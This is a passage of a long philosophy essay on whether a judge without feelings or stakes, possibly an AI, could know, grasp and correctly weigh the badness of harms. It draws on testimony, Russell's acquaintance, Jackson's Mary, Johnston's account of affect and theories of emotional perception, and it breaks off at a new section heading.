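# Whether a being to which nothing matters could know that harms matter

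## What it would mean to know that harms matter

Moral epistemology asks how anyone comes to know good from bad and right from wrong. One of its open questions is whether a being to which nothing matters could know that harms matter to others. Some philosophers hold that a being can fully grasp the badness of harm only through feeling, or only if it has something to lose. Others think a careful listener could learn it from what sufferers say and write. The dispute covers imaginary beings as well as real ones, including people born without pain, people who show little concern for anyone's suffering, and AI systems that have learned about harm from human language.

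Suppose a hospital has one anaesthetist to spare tonight and asks a judge where to send them. One patient faces a night of severe burn pain on one ward, and four patients face a night of dull backache on another. The judge, which need not be human, has never felt pain, fear, boredom, grief or any other suffering, and has never enjoyed anything. But it has read the medical literature on pain, many patients' memoirs and a fair amount of moral philosophy.

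### Knowing, grasping and weighing

The judge might know that both outcomes are bad. It would need a true belief with good grounds, and testimony (what other people say or write) often supplies good grounds. Most people who know that gout hurts have never had gout. Whether testimony can do the same for moral claims is more contested, but Harman (2019) holds in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* that it can. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* (2025) discusses a much-used example from the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor enjoys eating meat, but a friend she rightly trusts tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, though she may have very little idea why.

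Eleanor lacks grasp, which is a full appreciation of what a property such as wrongness or badness is. Someone can lack it while knowing that the property is there. Bourget's *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* describes Annie, who loves animals, can recite how slaughterhouses work, and buys meat every week. When she visits a slaughterhouse, she learns no new general facts about meat, but the facts she already knew become vivid to her and she turns vegetarian. Kauppinen's *How Emotions Grasp Value* (2024) takes a similar case from *Les misérables*, where the ex-convict Jean steals a boy's only coin, knowing that it is wrong, but feels the wrongness only that night, when he lies awake weeping. Kauppinen borrows from Michael Strevens the idea that a true belief needs security to count as knowledge and "perspicacity" to count as grasp, so a very secure belief can still have little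 perspicacity.

Philosophers disagree about whether grasp is conscious experience or a set of reasoning abilities, and some doubt that it differs in kind from knowledge. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* equates moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong. Even on that view, Eleanor could still have the knowledge without the understanding, because knowing one thing she learned from a friend is not a general ability.

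Knowledge and grasp won't get the anaesthetist to the right ward unless the judge also weighs the harms correctly, which means giving them the right relative importance. Suppose the night of burn pain has a true weight of 10 and each night of backache a true weight of 2. Suppose also, for simplicity, that harms to different people add up, though some philosophers deny this. Sparing the one burn patient is worth 10 and sparing the four patients with backache is worth 4 × 2 = 8, so the anaesthetist should go to the burns ward. If the judge instead gives the burn pain a weight of 7 and each night of backache its correct weight of 2, it still correctly ranks a night of burn pain as worse than a night of backache. But it compares 7 with 8 and sends the anaesthetist to the wrong ward.

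The judge chooses wrongly because it counts the severe harm as only 3.5 times the mild one. The true ratio is 5, and any ratio above 4 would lead to the correct choice here. A judge that halved the weight of every harm, to 5 and 1, would compare 5 with 4 and choose correctly. Underweighting all harms by the same proportion leads to wrong choices only when harms are weighed against something else, such as the anaesthetist's evening off. If the evening off has a weight of 6, it loses to a harm of 10 but beats the same harm halved to 5.

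An error in the ratio also leads to wrong choices in more cases as the number of harms grows. When one severe harm is weighed against mild ones, the judge that assigns 7 makes a clear mistake only if there are exactly four mild harms (at five, the true weights tie). With a hundred severe harms, it wrongly prefers to prevent the mild ones whenever they number between 351 and 499.

Someone who grasps a harm very well can still weigh it wrongly. A former burns patient might put a night of burn pain at 13 and a backache at 2, and so spare one person the night of pain rather than spare six people the backache. If the true weight of the night is 10, this is the wrong choice, because the six backaches total 12. Conversely, a judge with no grasp of either harm could look up the correct weights, 10 and 2, in a trustworthy table and get every such case right. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024)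 makes the related point that a person can understand why something is so but miss how it bears on what to do.

### Three ways for something to matter to the judge

"Nothing matters to the judge" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the judge has no affect (moods, emotions, felt desires or other feelings that present things as good or bad, appealing or repellent). It may mean that no aims guide the judge, so that it is no more inclined to call the anaesthetist than not to. Or it may mean that no outcome could leave the judge worse off.

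A being could apparently have aims without having feelings or anything at stake. Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* discusses angels, imagined by the philosopher David DeGrazia, that are conscious but feel nothing, and that aim to do certain things simply because those things are right. DeGrazia concludes that such beings have nothing "at stake", since they do not care, emotionally, whether they succeed. A patient under general anaesthesia, by contrast, temporarily has no feelings or active aims but still has a great deal to lose.

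Philosophers disagree about whether aims are possible without affect. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers thinks they are, and cites neuroscientists who find separate brain systems for wanting and liking. He also quotes Kant, who seems to have doubted it. Kant wrote that rational beings who felt no pleasure or displeasure would know all objects "without being moved by them".

Some of this depends on what counts as an aim. Chalmers and his opponents argue over Radioman, a character of Warren Quinn's who is disposed to turn on radios for no reason. If that disposition counts as an aim, very little is needed to have one, and having one is weak evidence that anything matters to Radioman. The judge would need something richer to count as caring, such as choosing the burns ward because it thinks relieving pain is worth doing.

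### Acquaintance and description

Much of the argument about what feeling adds to knowledge uses a distinction Bertrand Russell drew in *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description* (1911). He defined acquaintance as a "direct cognitive relation" to a thing, which is present to the mind without inference. Someone looking at a table is acquainted with its brown colour, and someone with toothache is acquainted with the ache. Knowing a thing by description means knowing it through truths about it. A voter may know that the candidate with the most votes will win, and know a good deal about what the winner will do, without knowing who the winner will be.

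On Russell's account, nobody is acquainted with anyone else's mind. In the chapter of the same title in his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, he says we learn of other people's feelings through what we see and hear of their bodies. So the judge and the kindest nurse on the ward both know this patient's burn pain by description. Russell thought description was important because it lets people get beyond their own experience.

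The nurse still has an advantage, though. Russell also held that we could not imagine other people's minds without acquaintance with our own, and that every proposition we understand must consist wholly of parts with which we are acquainted. The nurse can draw on experience to think of "a pain like my scald, only far worse and all night long". The judge has to think of it as "the state that makes people scream, that they would give almost anything to end, and that they remember with dread for years". That description may well pick out the right state. Whether "bad" is also a part that only feeling can supply remains open. Russell's principle does not settle this, since he allowed that people also know many general properties only by description.

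A judge that suffered once and now feels nothing may still be acquainted with suffering, depending on how long acquaintance lasts. Russell counted memory as a form of acquaintance, and said that we stay acquainted with things even when we are not thinking of them. Some later philosophers confine acquaintance to the moment of experience.

### Mary

Mary is the most famous case of someone who knows everything by description. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined her as a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, investigating the world through a black-and-white monitor. In Jackson (1986), *What Mary Didn't Know*, she learns from black-and-white books and televised lectures. She comes to know all the physical facts about colour vision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* notes that these include facts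 about what causes what and what role each brain state plays. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. It seems obvious that she learns something. If she does, Jackson argued, there are facts beyond the physical ones, so physicalism, the view that all facts are physical, is false.

Jackson meant the argument to cover bodily sensations as well. His list of what physical information leaves out begins with "the hurtfulness of pains". He later gave up the conclusion and became a physicalist. *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, counts more than a thousand published papers on what Mary did or did not know.

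Most of those papers concern physicalism, but Mary's case also bears on the judge, because inside the room she already knows that ripe tomatoes are red. Bourget uses her to argue that before her release she knows this fact and can reason about it but cannot grasp it. Some real people may be in a similar position. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, mentions the complete achromat, a person with no colour vision, who may believe that tomatoes are red without grasping it.

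So the story of Mary does not show that the judge cannot know that burn pain is bad. The badness of pain may be like the fact that tomatoes are red, which Mary could learn from a book, or like the look of red, which she could not. Jackson also gives Mary only physical information, whereas the judge has read accounts by patients who say that the pain was unbearable and that nobody should have to go through it.

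### Zombies and Vulcans

Two imaginary beings help separate how a mind functions, whether it has experiences, and whether any of those experiences are affective. The first is a philosophical zombie, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003) describes as physically identical to a human but without conscious experience. Few people, if any, think that zombies exist, but many think that we can coherently conceive of them. For most purposes, we can use a looser definition, in which a zombie functions exactly as a human does but experiences nothing. It flinches, says "that hurts", sits with the dying and writes moving essays on grief.

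A Vulcan, in Chalmers's sense, has conscious experience but no affect. It sees, thinks and acts, but never feels pain, pleasure, happiness or suffering. The name comes from *Star Trek*, though Chalmers points out that the television Vulcans have emotions and learn to control them. His Vulcans can have goals, such as advancing science or helping those around them, which they pursue because they judge them important.

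If a zombie could know everything about harm that a human knows, then functioning in the right way would be enough for that knowledge. If a zombie could not know this but a Vulcan could, the knowledge would require experience but not feeling. However, a Vulcan also functions differently from a human, since it never eats for enjoyment or loses its temper. If it turned out to be a worse judge of harm, the cause might be the missing feelings or the missing motives that normally go with them. Russell's principle is awkward to use against zombies, because it would rule out more than knowledge of harm. A being with no experience is acquainted with nothing, so on a strict reading of the principle it could not understand any proposition, including one about tables.

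Philosophers have mostly asked whether Vulcans matter morally, which bears only indirectly on what a Vulcan could know. But Chalmers takes it for granted that Vulcans can judge a goal valuable, while *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a blog post, expresses doubt that a being without affect could have a concept such as "wonderful". If that doubt is right, and extends to "terrible", a Vulcan cannot believe that harms matter, and questions about grasp and weighing do not arise.

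The same post puts a Vulcan's welfare permanently at zero, yet allows that gaining the capacity to feel would be good for it. A Vulcan might then have something to lose, a possible future in which it can feel, even though nothing in its present life is good or bad for it.

### Nine questions and three views

Crossing the three achievements with the three ways of mattering gives nine different questions.

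| | If the judge feels nothing | If no aims guide the judge | If the judge has nothing to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that harms matter | Can it learn this from testimony, as Eleanor learns about meat? | Is a belief that never moves it to act still a belief that harms *matter*? | Can it have good grounds for beliefs about a kind of loss it could never undergo? |
| Grasping their badness | Does every description of agony leave out what is bad about it? | Can anyone see badness fully and stay unmoved? | Does seeing why a loss is bad take being able to lose? |
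| Weighing them correctly | Can it get the ratio of 10 to 2 right without feeling how the two differ? | Would it take the trouble to find the right weights? | Does having no stake make it fairer, or careless? |

A yes in one cell does not imply a yes in the neighbouring cells. A Vulcan that cares about relieving pain belongs in the left-hand column, not the middle one. An argument that nobody could fully grasp agony and stay unmoved would have no bearing on whether a table of weights can be right.

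The acquaintance view, one of three in the debate, says that knowing or grasping the badness of harm requires the knower to have affect, now or in the past. It draws partly on Mark Johnston's argument that feeling discloses value. In *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, Atiq (2025) holds a stricter, related view, which traces indifference to a lack of acquaintance with the other person's own pain. Atiq accepts that probably nobody has ever had such acquaintance, and thinks that empathy only approximates it. Neither the nurse nor the judge meets that standard.

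On the stakes view, only a being with something to lose can recognise what matters, while on the description view, a being without affect or stakes could learn all it needs to know about harms from description and testimony.

The acquaintance view and the description view conflict less often than they seem to. Someone could consistently hold that only those who have suffered grasp how bad burn pain is, and that the judge knows it is bad and can learn to weigh it. The views conflict directly when defenders of the acquaintance view make the stronger claim that only those who have suffered can know that the pain is bad, or when defenders of the description view say that the judge needs to grasp how bad it is.

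## Johnston's argument that feeling discloses value

Anyone who holds the acquaintance view has to explain what feeling could add to a mind that already has plenty of information. Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, proposes that feeling can work rather like sight, by acquainting people with value that exists in the world whether or not anyone notices it.

Johnston comes to this idea through letters of recommendation. He read many of them as chair of a philosophy department, and noticed that even sincere praise is unconvincing when it is generic. Someone who is taken with a colleague picks out particular things about them, sometimes including small flaws, so specific praise is good evidence that the writer cares. Johnston then makes the stronger claim that we can see exactly how a person, an animal or a situation is appealing or repellent only if we respond to it with fitting affect.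 Without that response, he thinks, we are "aspect-blind", like someone who can see every line of a puzzle picture but not the face in it.

Johnston is concerned with highly specific values, which he calls sensuous values. Just as "red" covers many shades, including cherry red, "horrific" covers many particular ways of being horrific. Sensuous values fall under broad headings such as the beautiful, the charming, the banal, the sublime, the horrific, and the plainly appealing or repellent. He holds that someone who has never felt moved by the specific ways in which things are horrific is ignorant of those values, much as someone who has never seen cherry red can say little about its nature. Being moved need not involve agitation, since a cool response is sometimes fitting. Johnston sets emotions aside because he thinks they typically arise after a person already feels drawn to something or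 repelled by it.

### The cases

Johnston argues from what he calls the authority of affect. Feelings and tics both move people to act, but a feeling can also make the action intelligible to the person doing it, so that they feel no need to ask why they are doing it. Johnston thinks this happens because the feeling has shown them something good or bad. In most of his cases, he removes the feeling, leaves something else in place, and asks whether the action still makes sense to the person acting.

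Johnston models this on ordinary perception. Suppose someone suddenly becomes clairvoyant and starts having detailed convictions about the next room, without any images or sounds. They would find these convictions baffling and would want some reason to trust them, which only a track record could give. By contrast, people who hear their neighbours through the wall don't normally ask why they believe that someone is at home. Johnston uses this contrast to argue that a belief can be accurate without making sense to the person who has it.

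Johnston makes a parallel argument about desire, using a case similar to Radioman. He imagines having a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, with no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. The urge might well get him to turn them, but he would have no idea why he was doing it. So an urge can produce an action without making it intelligible. He thinks the action is unintelligible because the urge includes no sense of anything appealing about turning knobs, and he tries to show that the other available explanations fail.

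Johnston uses the example of a protein bar to argue against the suggestion that the urge is baffling because the man who has it does not judge that turning knobs is worthwhile. Johnston thinks he should put on weight, and so should eat his fifth bar of the day, but it is so unappetising that he can't. Leaving it uneaten goes against his judgement, yet he understands perfectly well why he does it. An opponent might reply that an action makes sense as long as the agent sees *some* good in it. So Johnston imagines forcing the bar down. He then sees some good in what he is doing, but still finds himself thinking "Why on earth am I doing this?"

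Someone might suspect half-heartedness in the example about putting on weight, but Johnston also describes a lecturer who is wholehearted. Teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time, the lecturer begins to hear their own words as if overhearing a stranger in a bus station. The students are enjoying the class. The lecturer sincerely believes that the subject is good for them, judges it a duty to carry on, and gets through the rest by willpower. Johnston points out that willpower can make up for missing motivation, but the lecture still feels hollow to the lecturer. So even a wholehearted judgement that something is worth doing cannot replace the feeling.

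Pleasure and relief don't seem to be enough to make an action make sense to the person doing it either. A person with a compulsion to wash their hands may be miserable until they wash and relieved afterwards, yet still find the washing senseless. Endorsing the desire is neither necessary nor enough. A chess addict who longs to stop playing online still understands exactly why they play, because they love chess. Someone with an automatic urge to shout obscenities in meetings might come to welcome the urge for the useful reputation it gives them, and still find the shouting absurd.

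The case closest to harm is the novice hunter. Johnston says that many experienced target-shooters wince and miss when they first try to shoot an animal, even one well within range. He thinks their revulsion reveals something about damaging a body, and that part of becoming a hunter is learning not to attend to it. Someone who lost the urge to turn doorknobs would have no reason to want it back, but someone revolted by damaging bodies would be troubled to find the revulsion fading and would try to keep it. Johnston thinks this makes sense only if the revulsion presents them with something that would still be there after the feeling had gone. He hopes this case rules out the view that the urge and the revulsion are both just psychological forces, one that happens to push and one that happens to hold back.

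A hardened hunter could answer that beginners are merely squeamish. Surgeons have to get over a similar revulsion, and their patients benefit. Johnston can allow this, because he claims only that *appropriate* affect discloses value. He accepts that anxiety narrows attention, that shame can make people hear slights nobody intended, and that a thoroughly corrupt person might be happily absorbed in running a concentration camp. But then no one can tell from a feeling alone whether it is appropriate.

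### Projectivism and dispositionalism

The cases concern what makes sense from the subject's own point of view, so Johnston needs a further step to reach value in the world. *Johnston on perception of values* (Speaks 2006), a set of lecture notes, lays out the options. Projectivists say that nothing, not even rotting meat, is really disgusting, and that people mistakenly project their own disgust onto a neutral world. Dispositionalists say that the meat really is disgusting, but that this consists in its power to disgust us. Johnston's own view, detectivism, is that the meat is disgusting in itself and that our disgust detects this.

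One common argument for projectivism comes from evolution. Ancestors who felt disgust at rotting meat caught fewer infections, so we would feel disgust whether or not anything was disgusting. Johnston replies that this history fits detectivism just as well, since our ancestors may have survived because they noticed how disgusting the meat was. Projectivists also point out that vultures like what revolts us. Johnston suggests that an environment can contain enough values for different species to detect different ones. Another argument for projectivism is that we can explain all our feelings without mentioning value, so we have no reason to believe in it. Johnston thinks this reasoning would leave nothing real except whatever is most fundamental in explanation. It would even rule out our ancestors' life among other animals, which the evolutionary argument takes for granted.

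Johnston admits that these replies do not refute projectivism. But he argues that a detectivist can explain the authority of affect in the same way as the authority of hearing, because both reveal something, whereas a projectivist has to explain the authority of affect away.

Johnston argues that dispositionalism is either circular or wrong. This view holds, for example, that a scene is beautiful if it has the power to appear beautiful to suitable viewers. If their experience presents them with beauty itself, then beauty is the power to present beauty, which makes it a part of itself, and Johnston thinks no property can be a part of itself.

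A dispositionalist might say instead that the experience contains only a *way* of presenting beauty, which Johnston calls M. He answers by sorting properties into levels. A way of presenting a property is on the same level as the property, and anything that has that way of presenting as a component is one level higher. Suppose M is on level 3. M presents beauty, so beauty is on level 3 too. But on this version of dispositionalism, beauty is the power to put people in touch with M, so it has M as a component and belongs on level 4. Beauty can't first appear on both levels. Johnston concedes that the proof depends on this picture of levels, which he would have to defend at some length.

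In the remaining version, the experience is just a distinctive feeling and does not present beauty. This is not circular, but it makes beauty resemble a tea's power to cause hallucinations. If hemlock tea gives one drinker pleasant hallucinations and another none, it would be absurd for the first to insist that the second *should* be hallucinating. The tea is pleasantly hallucinogenic for one of them and not for the other. Johnston argues that people treat beauty differently. Someone who finds a view beautiful when no one else does will try to get the others to see its beauty. If that fails, they will not conclude that the view is beautiful only for them, but that either they were wrong, perhaps out of sentimentality, or the others are blind to this kind of beauty.

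People can learn that the tea causes pleasant hallucinations by asking those who have drunk it, and asking a hundred drinkers gives better evidence than drinking one cup. If the badness of a burn were simply its power to make people feel dreadful, a judge that has never felt anything could establish it in the same way. An acquaintance view that rests on Johnston therefore depends on his being right that value is not a power of this kind.

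### Replies

*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published Johnston's paper, a reply by Ralph Wedgwood, and Johnston's answer in the same 2001 issue. In *Sensing values?*, Wedgwood (2001) argues that Johnston has not shown that projectivists and dispositionalists cannot explain the same facts equally well. He adds that affect might disclose objective values without literally being a way of sensing them.

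Speaks, citing Wedgwood, sketches how projectivists could explain the facts by combining explanations that Johnston rejects one at a time. Perhaps an action makes sense when the agent both judges it good and takes pleasure in it. The lecturer has the judgement without the pleasure, while the compulsive hand-washer feels relief but need not think the washing worthwhile.

Johnston briefly mentions the case that comes closest to having both, in which he is hungry enough to eat anything and wolfs down Twinkies. He presumably thinks it good to eat and enjoys satisfying his hunger, yet he says he can feel "a certain absurdity" in it. A defender of the combined explanation can reply that Johnston enjoys filling his stomach but not the Twinkies. Johnston might answer that enjoying the Twinkies would already be a way of sensing their appeal. But a projectivist can agree that the enjoyment matters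 and deny only that it reveals anything. So the cases do not rule out the combined explanation, and Wedgwood's complaint seems fair.

In her master's thesis, *What's Really Disgusting*, Carman (2009) sides with Johnston against projectivism. She gives an example similar to the protein bar. She finds bananas disgusting but sometimes makes herself eat one because nothing else is available, and she has ended up in tears while still thinking she had good reason to go on. But she defends dispositionalism, arguing that whether something is disgusting depends on the thing, the perceiver and the conditions.

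Carman's main argument comes from disagreement. Two people with excellent hearing might listen to the same flawless performance of Elgar's cello concerto, and one might find it ethereally beautiful and the other repulsive. If each detects a value in the music itself, the music is intrinsically both, and Carman thinks we then learn nothing about what the music is like. A detectivist could say that one listener is mistaken, but Carman replies that we have no way to check. People who disagree about the shape of a hole can see which objects pass through it, but affect is our only access to sensuous values.

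She also reports Johnston's answer in the symposium, *Is Affect Always Mere Effect?*, where he argues that it is circular to identify beauty with the power to present beauty. That power depends on the relation of presenting beauty, and the relation depends on beauty. If beauty were the power, it would therefore depend on itself.

According to Carman, Wedgwood thinks this is a problem only for someone who wants to give the essential structure of beauty, which dispositionalists need not want to do. Carman develops the point with an example from the philosopher J. A. Burgess. Defining a cow as anything that Prince Charles *knows* to be a cow would be useless, because we would have to find out whether the animal was a cow before we could tell whether he knew it. Defining a cow as anything he *believes* to be a cow is also circular, but we can apply that definition by asking him. Carman thinks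 the dispositionalist definition of the disgusting is usable in the same way, because we can find out whether people feel disgust at something without first settling whether it is disgusting.

This does seem to make the circle harmless, but if dispositionalists are no longer saying what disgustingness consists in, a detectivist could accept everything they say and add that disgustingness is there anyway. Carman also concludes that the concerto is ethereally beautiful "to me", a qualification that Johnston's tea example was meant to exclude. That may be tolerable for Elgar, but it is less so for the novice hunter, because "damaging bodies is repellent to me" leaves a hardened colleague with nothing to be wrong about. Carman limits the variation by appealing to standard perceivers in normal conditions, but she concedes that it is hard to say who they are.

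Vanello (2016), in *Emotion and Value*, agrees with Johnston that affect discloses value, but holds that the theory of perception behind Johnston's account cannot establish this. Vanello instead defends a kind of objectivity that depends on our responses, following David Wiggins and John McDowell, on whom Carman also draws.

### How far the argument reaches

Even if Johnston is right about sensuous values, the judge might still be able to know that harms matter. "Bad" is a far broader term than "horrific", which itself covers many specific values. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* draws a similar distinction for emotions, whose evaluations typically concern specific values, such as the disgusting or the fearsome, rather than simply the good or the bad. Some serious harms also have no repellent look or sound. A patient who dies peacefully under anaesthetic, without learning of the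 danger, has lost a great deal, but there may be nothing horrific to see.

Many people who know that a painless death is a loss have probably worked it out from what the person would otherwise have had, without feeling its badness. This counts against the reply that people feel the badness of such a death when they imagine it, although Johnston does think affect works on imagined scenes. His example is a gardener who pictures rhododendrons next to cherry laurels and recoils from the clash.

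Johnston wants more than a theory of specific values. In a footnote, he criticises philosophers such as Thomas Scanlon and Derek Parfit for starting from evaluative belief. He holds that ethical life begins with affect, and that perhaps nothing can make up for an initial failure to respond to the right things in the right way. A defender of the acquaintance view could build on this and argue that nobody would have arrived at the general truth that harms matter if nothing had ever repelled anyone. This is a plausible account of how people first came to know that truth, but others can know it without discovering it in the same way.

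Johnston says that reason can take judgements of sensuous value into account but cannot produce them. Read literally, this means that somebody has to do the feeling, but not necessarily the reasoner. The thesis may therefore not apply to a judge that is supplied with other people's judgements.

Johnston also leaves most of the weighing to reason. Feelings conflict, and no single one settles what to do on a larger scale. Considered evaluative beliefs can have authority over feelings because they sum up many past responses and how well those responses held up in later experience and action. Johnston compares such a belief to a servant who has had time to take a larger view. So even on his account, someone choosing between one burn patient and four patients with backache should not decide by which ward's suffering is more vivid to them.

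But Johnston holds that evaluative beliefs have this authority only when people have gained them from experience, not when the beliefs are "simply conventional". A belief the judge took from patients' memoirs might count as merely conventional, since the judge has never tested it against any response of its own.

Johnston allows that clairvoyant convictions could become justified once they had proved reliable, and the judge might likewise learn which witnesses to trust. It could even apply his observation about praise and give more weight to witnesses whose accounts are specific. The clairvoyant, however, can check a conviction by walking next door and looking. The judge can check reports of pain against other reports, and against what patients do to avoid it, but it can never compare them with an experience of its own. This is a real handicap, and Mary had the same one with colour before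 she left her room, but we do not usually think it prevents knowledge.

The judge seems bound to miss the specific character of each harm. When Johnston tastes a calvados, he is aware of an exact astringency, but the word "astringent" fits many other drinks as well. He thinks language may never capture the full specificity of what we sense. Likewise, a memoir can convey that a night in the burns ward was horrific, and a good deal about how, but not exactly how. This limits how fully the judge grasps the harm, but not necessarily what the judge knows.

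It is less clear whether the gap would make the judge weigh harms badly. Johnston compares people who do right without feeling to an archer who has no fingers and still wins a gold medal. He regards the missing feeling as an ethical defect, but in the comparison it does not prevent success. He also thinks that a grandmaster sees deeply into a position partly through caring about it, and that one who stops caring will gradually see less. Yet he notes that chess programs, which by 2001 could beat every human player, do it by brute calculation and without any interest in the game. However, a program can find good moves without a feel for good positions because the rules of chess fix what counts as winning, and the judge has no such rule by which to check whether it has weighed two harms correctly.

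The judge would therefore have to work from cases that people have already judged, and it would have the most trouble with new ones. Suppose a hospital introduces a procedure that patients find degrading in a way nobody has yet described. A nurse with fitting feelings might notice this straight away, but the judge could notice it only if the procedure resembled earlier cases in ways it could detect. Johnston's own view offers the judge some hope, because he takes the garish clash in the imagined garden to depend on how the shrubs are arranged, so some pattern should link the neutral facts to the value. But the pattern may be one that only a creature with the right feelings would find. Carman observes that the things she finds disgusting, such as rotting meat and certain pieces of music, seem to have no physical property in common. If degrading treatment is as varied as that, the judge might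 fail to recognize a new case even after learning from a thousand examples.

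## Whether emotions perceive value or only help us grasp it

Johnston set emotions aside, but other philosophers have compared emotions themselves with sight. On the perceptual theory of emotion, fear presents a dog as dangerous much as vision presents a ball as red. If this is right, people with emotions have a source of knowledge about good and bad that the judge lacks, though the judge might still get the same knowledge elsewhere.

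### The perceptual theory of emotion

Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, lists several features that emotions share with sensory experiences. There is something it is like to have either. Both can be correct or incorrect, since we can fear a harmless dog, just as we can see a straight stick in water as bent. Events trigger both, and we can't start or stop either at will. Both can persist when we know they are mistaken, and we don't reach either by inference. Both represent things by degrees, so more intense fear represents a greater danger. According to *Is the Perceptual Model of Emotions Still a Good Competitor?*, defenders of the perceptual theory hold that we can feel fear without having the concept of danger, just as we can see a circle without having the concept of one.

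The theory would also explain how emotions could justify beliefs. Someone who sees a red table can believe that it is red without inferring this from anything else. Jonathan Mitchell, in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, considers the parallel claim that feeling disgust at a public execution gives someone a reason to believe that the execution is disgusting. Most defenders of this claim, including Sabine Döring, hold that further evidence can defeat this reason.

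Tappolet admits that emotions differ from sensory experiences in many ways. We have no organ for detecting danger. We have to see, remember or imagine a dog before we can fear it, and we can fear monsters that don't exist. Emotions are also pleasant or unpleasant, often move us to act, and vary with culture and mood. She replies that these differences show only that emotions are not *sensory* experiences. People perceive the position of their own limbs without using anything we would normally call a sense organ. She counts any awareness of things and their qualities as perception, but doesn't mind if people who find this too broad call emotions "quasi-perceptions" instead.

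Whether emotions can give us knowledge, as perception does, probably matters more than whether we call them perceptions. Some objections to the perceptual theory suggest that emotions cannot give us knowledge in this way.

### Asking people why they feel as they do

Mitchell discusses two objections by the philosopher Michael Brady. The first is that emotions, unlike perceptions, invite requests for reasons. It would be odd to ask someone looking at an oak why they see it as a tree, unless we wanted a neuroscientific explanation. But Brady thinks it always makes sense to ask why someone is afraid of a dog. A good answer would be "it has sharp teeth and a short temper," not "I just am." He concludes that an emotion can never be a conclusive reason for an evaluative belief.

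Mitchell replies with the example of a funeral. Nobody needs to ask a mourner why she is sad that a close relative has died. An acquaintance who hasn't heard the news might later ask why she is sad, but they would be asking what had happened. Once they know, she has nothing left to justify. Brady claims that such questions are *always* appropriate, so a single counterexample is enough to refute him.

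Someone might object that the question is unnecessary only because we already know that the death of a close relative is usually bad. Mitchell answers that we recognise, more specifically, that this death is bad for her, and that we can't easily separate this fact from her grief. This seems plausible, but it doesn't help the acquaintance view much, because the other guests can recognise her loss without grieving themselves. If they can tell from her grief that the death is bad for her, a judge that had learned to recognise grief could presumably tell too.

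Mitchell also tries to explain why people so often ask for reasons in other cases. Fear presents something as dangerous *for me*, so it can be wrong about the thing or about how the thing relates to me. A house spider, for example, is dangerous to flies but not to the person who fears it. Emotions also involve felt approval or disapproval, which ordinary seeing does not. An emotion can therefore go wrong in more ways, which gives us more reason to ask about it, but it doesn't follow that emotions are never right. Tappolet adds that a dog is fearsome *because* of features such as its teeth, so it is natural to ask about those features.

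Brady's second objection is that emotions would have to justify themselves. Many philosophers think that to call a dog dangerous is partly to say that fear of it is appropriate. If they are right, and my fear is evidence that the dog is dangerous, then my fear is also evidence that it is itself appropriate. Mitchell accepts that my being afraid is not in itself evidence of danger. He thinks my reason to believe the dog is dangerous comes from its appearing dangerous, in an experience where my fear feels like a fitting response to it. By contrast, some people with a phobia of spiders may experience their revulsion as something that spiders merely cause.

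This seems to avoid the circle, but a bigot's contempt may also feel fitting. So the feeling that an emotion is fitting can give us only a provisional reason, whose strength depends on how often such feelings are right.

### Unreliable emotions

Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, accepts that emotions are often wrong. People who grow up in a homophobic society may feel indignant when they see a gay couple being affectionate in public. Hangovers, irritating noises and perhaps bad smells also seem to affect moral emotions, though Hutton treats this evidence as provisional because of the replication crisis in social psychology. If someone often forms false beliefs by trusting their emotions, even the true beliefs they form this way do not seem to be knowledge.

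Hutton replies that someone can form reliable beliefs from unreliable experiences. Imagine that Amina and Saira both have excellent eyesight by day and terrible eyesight at night. Each has 500 visual experiences in daylight, of which 99% are accurate, and 500 at night, of which only 50% are. Amina always believes what she sees, so 745 of her 1,000 beliefs are true. Saira suspends judgement at night, so she forms only 500 beliefs, but 495 of them (99%) are true.

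People can filter their emotions in a similar way. Suppose that 800 of Amina's next 1,000 moral emotions fit their objects and 200 do not. She has a negative emotion, such as embarrassment at her own indignation, about 160 of the unfitting emotions and 40 of the fitting ones. She also has feelings of doubt, which partly overlap with these negative emotions. Hutton calculates how she would do if she suspended judgement in response to these signs.

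| What Amina does | Beliefs formed | True beliefs | Proportion true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts every emotion | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Suspends judgement when embarrassed | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Also suspends judgement when in doubt | 760 | 752 | 98.9% |

These numbers are illustrative and generous. Amina's embarrassment catches four-fifths of her errors and wrongly silences only one-twentieth of her fitting emotions. If it caught half the errors and silenced a quarter of the fitting emotions, she would form 700 beliefs, of which 600 (about 86%) would be true. In the last row, her doubts also catch 32 of the 40 errors that her embarrassment missed. They are unlikely to do so when the errors come from a prejudice that everyone around her shares, since such a prejudice may never cause her embarrassment or doubt.

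Other people can help someone notice that an emotion is unfitting. If Amina and a friend each have an independent 95% chance of noticing a sign of this, the chance that at least one of them will notice is 99.75%. But if they share a prejudice, their chances are not independent. Hutton concedes that some people's emotions are too distorted, or their errors too hard to notice, for them to gain moral knowledge in this way. He also concedes that if certain radical moral theories were true, such as the utilitarian view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, probably no one's emotions could be corrected.

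Still, the argument shows how people with imperfect emotions could learn moral truths from them, though not that emotions are the only way to learn these truths. A person could notice some of Hutton's signs of error, such as a clash with existing beliefs or with other people's reactions, without feeling anything. The judge could use similar signs to decide how much to trust patients' feelings. For example, it could give less weight to a complaint that the patient withdrew the next morning, or that conflicted with everything else the patient had said.

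### Fear against better judgement

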